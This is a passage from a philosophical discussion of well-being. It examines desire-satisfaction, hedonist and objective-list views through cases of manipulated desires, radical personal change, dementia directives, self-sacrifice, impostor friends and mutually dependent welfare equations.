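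Christoph Fehige applies this reasoning to all desires. Suppose we give Kate a pill that makes her want the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House to be red, and we paint the tree red. Fehige thinks we have done her no good. In his view, a frustrated desire is bad for a person, but a new satisfied desire leaves her no better off than if she had never had it. A desire of strength *s* therefore counts as −*s* if frustrated and 0 if satisfied.

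This gives a plausible verdict about the drug and the tree, but it doesn't help with Nora. If we count only the desires she has in her forties, she scores 0 whether she wants to leave and leaves, or her brothers make her want to stay and she stays. On Fehige's view, we can't benefit someone by adding a desire, but we can replace one of her desires with another without making her worse off. The view also implies that someone who falls in love with music, and can play as much as she likes, is no better off in that respect than if she had never cared about music.

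Another approach is to test how a desire arose. Brandt asks whether it would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly considered the relevant facts. John Christman asks whether the person would have resisted the process that produced the desire if she had paid attention to it. Sumner's requirement that happiness be autonomous is similar. Nora's desire to stay would probably fail Christman's test, since her brothers' campaign works only because she doesn't notice it. If the desire is then given no weight, running the farm scores 0 instead of +60, and the campaign is worse for her than letting her change her mind and leave.

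But if the desire counts for nothing, driving her off the farm she loves wouldn't frustrate any desire that matters to her welfare, which is hard to accept. We could give the desire some weight, but less than usual, but we would then have to decide how much.

### Changes that reach further down

A test of origins may also exclude desires that seem good. *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change* (Hawkins 2019) describes Sharon, a talented painter with recurrent severe depression. Sharon thinks of her depression as something she must endure to be creative, and has even become rather proud of it. Medication would end the depression but also alter her personality, and she would give up painting. She doesn't want this. If she took the medication, however, she would find other work just as fulfilling, accomplish more, and form lasting relationships that her illness now rules out. Looking back,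 she would consider it an excellent choice.

Hawkins calls a change radical if it alters several of a person's core values or some deeper feature of her psychology, such as a major personality trait. She thinks most very radical changes are bad for people, but suspects most readers will agree that the medication would be good for Sharon.

Sharon's new desires would come from a drug, and she would resist the process if we explained it to her beforehand. Her desires therefore don't count if a desire must come from a process the person would accept in advance. They do count if she only has to approve of the change afterwards, but so does Nora's desire to stay, because a thorough enough manipulation also produces approval. We also can't say that people benefit only from satisfying desires they already have, since Sharon would then gain nothing from work and relationships she came to love. The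 difference between the two cases may lie in what the new lives contain. Sharon's would have less misery and more friendship, while Nora's would have a farm she would otherwise have been glad to leave. Hedonists and list theorists can say this directly. A desire theorist might say that Sharon already wants not to suffer, but that explains only part of the benefit.

Hawkins explains the case with her future-based reasons view, on which we have most reason, as far as our own welfare is concerned, to choose the future that contains the most welfare for us. How good something will be for a person at a future time depends on what she and the world are like then, not on what she wants now or wanted in the past. This makes welfare moment-internalist, but not subject-internalist, because it also depends on the world.

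According to Hawkins, the framework is compatible with hedonism and objective-list theories but rules out desire theories and the idea that a life's shape matters. Concurrentism seems to be an exception among desire theories, since it holds that what is good for Sharon at forty-five depends on what she wants at forty-five and whether she has it then. A concurrentist can therefore agree that she should take the medication, whereas Dorsey would have to weigh her new satisfactions against all the years she wanted to keep painting.

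Hawkins acknowledges that her framework, as it stands, seems to approve too many changes. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* gives the example of a happy person with a fulfilling life who could take a pill that would increase her subjective well-being over her lifetime, but would make her abandon her goals, her career and the people she loves. The paper suggests that taking the pill could be worse for her if she would rather honour her present attachments. Suppose those attachments would give her 10 units of welfare a year for thirty years, and the new ones 12. The pill would then give her 60 more units in total, so on the future-based view, she should take it.

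Hawkins argues that the obvious solutions based on identity fail. One such solution is that the person who took the pill would no longer be herself, but Sharon also changes deeply, and her change seems good. Hawkins argues that a more sophisticated solution would have to explain how a person's self is related to her welfare.

### Whose values count in dementia

Dementia can change what people care about without their choosing it. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins (2014) describes Rupina, who wrote an advance directive refusing treatment for any potentially fatal condition if she developed Alzheimer's disease. She knew that some patients are happy, but she didn't want her life to end with a period of dementia. She now has the disease, is content most of the time, still cares about many things, and has told her caregivers that she is afraid of dying. If she gets pneumonia, would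 it be better for her to have antibiotics?

Ronald Dworkin and Jeff McMahan think it would be better for someone like Rupina to die. Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion*, distinguishes experiential interests, such as having pleasant experiences, from critical interests, which reflect a person's judgments about what makes a life good. As Hawkins reconstructs his argument:

1. Rupina's directive expresses a critical interest.
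2. At her stage of the disease she has only experiential interests.
3. Critical interests matter more to a person's overall welfare than experiential ones.
4. Her earlier critical interest still counts, although she no longer has the desire behind it.
5. So it is better for her if her caregivers follow the directive.

Dworkin also rejects the experience requirement, so he thinks satisfying the old desire can be good for Rupina even though she can't appreciate it. Hawkins points out that this case is unlike the usual examples of unfelt harms and benefits. Nagel's betrayed man never learns what his friends are doing, but if Rupina's caregivers withheld treatment, she would understand that she was in danger and be frightened.

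Hawkins rejects the fourth step, even though Rupina formed her earlier desire as a competent, autonomous adult. Hawkins argues that this may give us a reason to respect Rupina's decision, but doesn't show that following it is good for her. People sometimes live by values they have chosen carefully and still judge themselves no better off. Hawkins also denies that improving someone's life as a whole is by itself a reason to do something for that person's sake. She thinks antibiotics are best for Rupina, but leaves open whether the directive should prevail out of respect.

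If we use the time-of-desire view to defend Dworkin's conclusion, that conclusion depends heavily on when Rupina wrote the directive. Suppose she had wanted for twenty years, with strength 8, to refuse such treatment, and antibiotics would give her three more years during which she would want, with strength 6, to live. Treatment would then be worth −160 + 18 = −142. If she had formed the earlier desire only two years before she lost it, treatment would be worth −16 + 18 = +2. Dworkin ranks critical interests above experiential ones instead of adding up desires in this way.

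Rebecca Dresser holds that a patient's interests depend on her present physical and mental capacities. She thinks dignity and privacy may matter to most people but can't affect the welfare of many patients with severe impairments. Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that past values can matter eventually, but she thinks Dworkin turns to them too soon, because many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still value things. They can say what makes something worthwhile and recognize that they might be mistaken, and they don't need a view of their lives as a whole to do so. Jaworska later argued that being able to care about something is enough for a person's present outlook to determine what is good for her.

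Franklin-Hall objects that neither Dworkin nor Jaworska explains why a person's former values should matter only after she has lost some general capacity. If they matter at all, it is unclear why they don't matter for everyone. He proposes considering each value separately and asking whether the person can still understand what she used to value and why. If she can but no longer holds the value, she has revised it, and it no longer counts. If she can't, the value still reflects her last real judgment, even if she now cares about other things.

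He applies this to less dramatic cases than Rupina's, because he thinks life-and-death decisions can distort our judgment. Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia, enjoys giving her friends heirlooms she used to want to keep in the family. If she still understands why they mattered to her, she may simply have changed her mind. If not, her earlier wish is a reason to keep some of them, though her pleasure in giving them away also counts. Mr. Amato is content in a care home, where he walks around half undressed and doesn't mind. He used to think privacy and propriety were essential to a dignified life. If he can no longer understand that, it may still be good for him if the staff help him dress.

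This proposal explains why Nora's former ambition needn't count. She remembers why she wanted the farm and can reconsider that ambition, as Brandt's fifty-year-old can reconsider his wish to ride a roller coaster. But Dresser could accept that Mr. Amato never revised his view and still ask how he benefits now if the staff act on it. Franklin-Hall's test identifies which values he has given up, but we need a further argument that a value he can't understand can still determine what is good for him. Someone who thinks benefits can belong to a life as a whole, rather than to any particular time in it, may find it easier to give that argument. Hawkins would reject the argument for the same reason she rejects Dworkin's.

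### The hedonist's answer

A hedonist doesn't need to decide whose values count. Rupina enjoys her life, so the antibiotics are good for her if she will go on enjoying it. Sharon should take the medication because she will be happier. Nora should leave the farm if she would enjoy her forties more elsewhere, and the hedonist doesn't have to compare what she wanted at thirty-five with what she wants at forty-five. Mr. Amato's former sense of propriety matters only if being half undressed in public upsets him or leads to something that does.

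But if the brothers' campaign makes Nora as happy on the farm as she would have been elsewhere, simple hedonism implies that it didn't harm her. It also implies that the happy person with the fulfilling life should take the pill, because she will be happier with her new goals and friends. The hedonist can point out that taking it would hurt her family, but that concerns her family's welfare, not hers. The hedonist can also point out that in real life, people who abandon everything they love are rarely happier for it, but the example stipulates that she will be. If she had no family and still refused the pill because she didn't want to stop loving her friends, the hedonist would have to say that she was making her own life worse.

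## Relationships and concern for other people

Parfit imagines feeling sympathy for a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) discusses a version in which you meet the stranger on a train and come to want very much for him to recover. He later does, but you never see or hear of him again. The question is whether his recovery makes you better off.

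According to the simple desire theory, you are better off, just as Sheila is if the squirrel survives. Mark Lukas accepts this result, but most philosophers think it counts far too many things as part of our welfare. We want wars to end and strangers to flourish, and it is hard to believe that our own lives go better whenever these things happen.

Heathwood finds it more plausible that you benefit if you learn of the stranger's recovery than if you never hear of it. Barrett disagrees, even if you kept the desire for years and somebody told you at once. Your relief would be pleasant, but the question is whether the recovery itself benefits you. Counting only idealised desires doesn't solve the problem either, because the recovery is worth wanting and you would still want it if you knew all the facts.

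### Whether anyone can sacrifice her own good

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, raised a related objection to theories that identify a person's interests with what she would most want if she were informed. An act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary, the person must know what she is giving up, and the act must be worse for her than something else she could have done. But on these theories, a person who acts voluntarily does what she most wants, and if she also knows the facts, what she most wants is best for her. Self-sacrifice would then be impossible. This holds even when she acts from duty, because Overvold uses "want" to cover any motive.

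In one example, a father who isn't rich wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college. He takes his own life and makes it look like an accident, so that his insurance will pay for their education. The sons go on to lead happy lives. If the outcome he most wanted was the best one for him, he sacrificed nothing, which is absurd.

Heathwood (2011) replies in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* that this objection applies to only one form of the desire theory, on which the better life for the father is the one he now prefers. The form that adds up satisfied and frustrated desires avoids the objection because it also counts desires he doesn't have yet. Suppose his wish for his sons counts for 10 if it comes true and −10 if it doesn't, and his other desires would add a net 50 over the decades he would lose by dying. Dying is then worth 10 to him and living is worth 50 − 10 = 40. He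 prefers to die even though this is worse for him by 30, and he can know this when he chooses.

Heathwood argues that an informed person could prefer a life with less desire satisfaction, because knowing what we will want later doesn't always make us want it now. People who put off going to the dentist are an example. He also imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one, she would enjoy decadence and not mind that everyone else was miserable. In the other, she would toil and hate it, and not care that everyone else was flourishing. She chooses the life of toil because she cares about other people now.

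These cases depend on desires the person would have later. Heathwood therefore considers Alice, who badly wants to go dancing on Friday night but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. If she stays there all evening, she seems to want to be there more than to dance, and so to get more of what she wants by staying.

Heathwood thinks this reasoning uses the wrong desires. Suppose that at the soup kitchen she wants to be there with strength 6 and to be dancing with strength 5, so her evening scores 6 − 5 = 1. At the disco she might have wanted to dance with strength 9 and to be at the soup kitchen with strength only 2, for a score of 9 − 2 = 7. Volunteering would then have left her 6 points worse off. A critic can stipulate that her desires would have been the same at the disco, which would have scored 5 − 6 = −1. But then she would have spent the night wishing she were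 at the soup kitchen, and Heathwood thinks it is not clear in that case that she gave anything up by volunteering.

This answer is less convincing when a generous person never learns what she achieved. Suppose the stranger will die unless you spend your holiday savings on his treatment. You want him to recover with strength 8 and want the holiday with strength 5, whatever you do. If you pay, he recovers and you score 8 − 5 = 3. If you go on holiday, you score 5 − 8 = −3. The simple theory implies that paying leaves you better off by 6 than going on holiday would, even if you never hear whether he lived. So the theory allows for self-sacrifice, as Heathwood says, but it still implies that some sacrifices benefit the people who make them. He does not claim that the theory needs no refinement.

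### Wanting something for someone's sake

Overvold would count only desires for outcomes that can occur at a given time only if the person exists then. This includes your desire to eat a good meal but not your desire for the stranger to recover, which could happen even if you didn't exist. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991), Brandt called this restriction counterintuitive. By then he rejected the desire theory altogether, partly because he thought we don't consider an event worthwhile unless we like it when it happens.

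Which desires the restriction excludes depends on how we word them. Suppose a mother wants her daughter to win an award. This desire doesn't count, because the daughter could win after her mother's death. But if the mother wants to be in the audience when her daughter wins, that desire does count, and many parents want both without distinguishing them. Barrett also points out that nobody can do her duty without existing. A person's desire to do her duty would therefore count toward her welfare even when doing it ruined her, and the problem of self-sacrifice would return.

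Barrett proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it *for her own sake*. Philosophers usually treat a desire as a relation between an agent *A*, a proposition *x* that she wants to be true, and a strength *s*. He adds a target *t*, the one for whose sake she wants it:

*D*(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*)

On his view, the desire bears on *A*'s welfare only when *t* is *A* herself. You want the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so his recovery doesn't benefit you. Heathwood notes that Sidgwick had already limited his discussion of the desire theory to what a man desires for himself and "not benevolently for others".

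To show that desires have targets, meaning those for whose sake we want something, Barrett imagines a woman who accuses her father of wanting her to win an award for his sake rather than hers. His desire could have the same object and strength in either case. The difference may be that he wants the award only as a means to something else, such as his own warm glow or his daughter's, but this can't explain every case. You might want a friend's child to survive an accident without wanting it as a means to anything, and still want it for the child's sake, your friend's, or nobody's in particular.

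The table shows when a daughter's award benefits her mother, assuming that the mother wants only that her daughter win and ignoring any pleasure the mother takes in the news.

| Desires that count | For her daughter's sake, and she hears | For her daughter's sake, and she never hears | For her own sake, and she hears | For her own sake, and she never hears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **All of them** | Benefits | Benefits | Benefits | Benefits |
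| **Those about herself** | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |
| **Those she knows are satisfied** | Benefits | No benefit | Benefits | No benefit |
| **Those held for her own sake** | No benefit | No benefit | Benefits | Benefits |

Heathwood thinks that devoted parents sometimes benefit when their altruistic wishes for their children come true, which counts against the second and fourth rows. Barrett can reply that hardly any parent's wishes are purely altruistic. In close relationships, he says, we want the other person's life to go well for our own sake as well as theirs. If the mother wants the award with strength 6 for her daughter's sake and strength 2 for her own, the award is worth 2 to her. She probably also wants, for her own sake, to share her daughter's joy. On Barrett's view, a mother with no such wishes would benefit from the award only through any pleasure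 she wanted for herself, and this isn't obviously wrong.

Barrett thinks it would be bizarre to want the stranger to recover for *your* sake unless something explained the desire, such as a sudden feeling of kinship. Given such an explanation, the claim that you benefit would seem less strange. Without one, he would treat the desire like a desire to count blades of grass, a kind of desire that is a problem for desire theories generally.

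A more serious objection is that the view is circular. If wanting the award for her own sake just means wanting it as something good for her, Barrett has used the idea of what is good for the mother to explain what is good for her. He answers that having a target is a psychological fact about a desire, and that we can want something for a person's sake even if it does them no good.

A subtler version of the charge says that to want something for someone's sake is to want it while *thinking* it good for her. Barrett argues that even this wouldn't be circular, just as it isn't circular to say that an act is wrong if most people believe it is wrong. The comparison doesn't help him much, because if an act's being wrong consisted in people believing it wrong, it would be unclear what they believed about it. Similarly, if something's being good for the mother consisted in her wanting it while thinking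 it good for her, it would be unclear what she was thinking about it.

His stronger reply is that the analysis is false. A father might tell his villainous but thriving son that he wants him to become a good person, for the son's own sake, even if it makes the son worse off. This seems to make sense, so wanting something for someone's sake can't require thinking it will increase their welfare.

That answers the charge of circularity, but we still need a way to tell whose sake someone wants something for. If our only reason for saying that you want the stranger's recovery for his sake is that we already think it doesn't benefit you, the proposal gives that judgment no support. We could instead look at what happens when people's interests conflict. Suppose the mother learns that winning would make her daughter miserable. If she stops wanting her daughter to win, she probably wanted it for her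 daughter's sake. If she still wants it just as much, she may have wanted it for her own. This test is imperfect, since she might want the best candidate to win for nobody's sake, but it doesn't require us to know what is good for the mother.

Limiting the theory in this way doesn't make welfare depend only on inner states. Ann and Bea presumably both want real readers for their own sake, so Ann is still better off than Bea.

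### A perfect impostor

Iris has had dinner every Thursday for twenty years with Paul, her closest friend. One week Paul moves abroad and forgets her, and an impostor who looks, talks and jokes exactly as he did takes his place. Iris never notices. A second Iris is exactly like the first in body and mind at every moment, but her Paul stayed. Is the first Iris worse off?

The impostor's feelings may matter. He might be an actor who is bored by Iris, or he might care about her as much as Paul did.

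| View | The impostor is acting | The impostor cares about her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Subject-internalism** | No worse off | No worse off |
| **Desire satisfaction** | Worse off if she wants a friend who cares about her | Worse off if she wants Paul himself |
| **Objective list that includes friendship** | Worse off, because she has lost a friend | Depends on whether friendship needs a shared past |

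The actor's case resembles the undetected betrayals discussed earlier, but the caring impostor raises a new question because Iris still has someone's affection. If friendship requires only that two people care about each other now, she has a friend from the first Thursday. If it requires a shared past, the friendship can only develop over time, and how good it is for her today depends on earlier years. A list theorist who accepts moment-internalism would therefore have to choose the first account.

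Friendship seems to be more than a feeling because friends are not interchangeable. If Iris valued only the warmth she felt on Thursdays, she should be willing to exchange Paul for anyone who made her feel equally warm, and people who love their friends aren't willing to do this. But a hedonist can accept that love is directed at a particular person and still say that it benefits us only through how it feels, since what Iris cares about may differ from what is good for her. To conclude that losing Paul would make her worse off even if someone else made her feel equally warm, we need a further premise, such as that it is good for people to have what they love.

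Jeff McMahan claims that some dimensions of welfare are relational. Other dimensions, such as freedom from pain, could still be entirely inner, but subject-internalism is false if even one dimension is relational.

We can also keep the relation and remove the feeling. Suppose Paul stays, but for a year Iris is too depressed to feel anything when he visits. She would still do anything for him. If friendship is good for us only as a feeling, it doesn't benefit her that year, except perhaps by helping her recover. A list theorist can say that she still has something good in her life. It is harder to be confident about this case than about the actor. Someone who thinks that the actor makes Iris worse off, but that Paul's visits don't benefit her while she feels nothing, can return to the view that a friendship must be both real and enjoyed to benefit us.

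### When two people share each other's welfare

Suppose Iris and Paul are real friends again. Each has 10 units of welfare of their own, and each also gets half of the other's welfare. If *w* is Iris's level and *v* is Paul's, then

*w* = 10 + ½*v*
*v* = 10 + ½*w*

and each is at level 20. We can see how this comes about by starting with 10 units each. Half of the other's 10 raises both to 15, half of 15 raises them to 17.5, and the levels keep rising by smaller and smaller amounts toward 20.

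If each instead gives the other's welfare a weight of *k*, the solution is *w* = *v* = 10/(1 − *k*), as long as *k* isn't 1.

| Weight on the other's welfare | Level of each |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1 | No solution |
| 2 | −10 |

If each friend counts the other's welfare fully, *w* would have to equal *w* + 10, which is impossible for any finite number. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, use a similar example from David Pearce and also discuss the case where each friend gives the other's welfare a weight of 2. The equations then have a solution, but it is absurd, because giving either friend more of their own goods makes both worse off.

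Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when equations like these give each person a unique level of utility for every distribution of goods. His answer uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices, which applies, roughly, when each person's own level has more weight than everyone else's combined. He extends it to infinite sequences of people to study concern between generations. When two people wish each other well, the levels make sense only if the weights they give each other's welfare multiply to less than 1. Iris can therefore count Paul's welfare fully if he counts only half of hers, which puts her at 40 and him at 30.

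Some equations of this kind have more than one solution. Ray and Vohra cite an example from Vásquez and Weretka in which each person's level is the square root of the other's, so both could be at 0 or both at 1. This would be a very strange theory of welfare, because one couple could be better off than another that was alike in every other respect.

It is doubtful, however, that these sums describe welfare at all. Bergstrom also identifies which different systems of equations lead to the same preferences. Suppose Iris has *x* units of her own and Paul has *y*. If each person's level includes half of the other's, Iris's level is 4/3 × (*x* + ½*y*). The simpler formula *x* + ½*y* ranks every possible distribution in the same order. But when each has 10 units, the first formula puts her at 20 and the second at 15. Someone who thinks that her concern for Paul affects her choices but not her welfare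 would put her at 10. She would make the same choices in all three cases, so we can't determine from her choices which number is right.

For some purposes this doesn't matter. Dziewulski and Wozny (2026) represent a parent's altruism by a function that takes the child's preferences and gives the parent's own, without adopting any account of welfare. Hurka explains that your child's pleasure may have more value *relative to you*, so that you have more reason to care about it, without being part of your well-being. W. D. Ross went further and held that, relative to you, only other people's pleasure is good. This is coherent as a claim about what you should pursue, but nobody thinks your welfare consists only of other people's pleasure.

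This also removes the difficulty about counting someone fully. A mother and son could each care twice as much about the other's 10 units as about their own, and 10 + 2 × 10 = 30 would measure how strongly each favours the outcome. This figure does not grow without limit, because each counts only what the other has apart from their mutual concern. The equations fail when each person's concern is part of their own welfare and the other counts that welfare in turn.

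A hedonist can accept the equations as a prediction about feelings. Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* sets a puzzle about a Romeo and Juliet who love spaghetti and each other. Each can see the other's happiness on a hedonimeter, or pleasure gauge, worn on the abdomen. If Romeo becomes happier when he sees that Juliet is happy, his extra happiness is a pleasure of his own, and Juliet is only its cause. If each gave the other's happiness full weight, each would gain another 10 units in every round. No human being could keep that up for long, so the weights would have to fall as their happiness rose.

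On the other interpretation, Paul's welfare is part of Iris's even when she doesn't know how he is. Suppose he gains 3 units of his own without her knowing. With weights of one half, his level rises to 24 and hers rises from 20 to 22. Her gain is much like benefiting from the stranger's recovery, except that Paul is her friend. Barrett can explain why the friendship makes a difference if Iris wants Paul to do well for her own sake as well as his. But then the weight on his welfare should reflect only what she wants for her own sake, and it might be far below one half even if she would give up almost anything for him.
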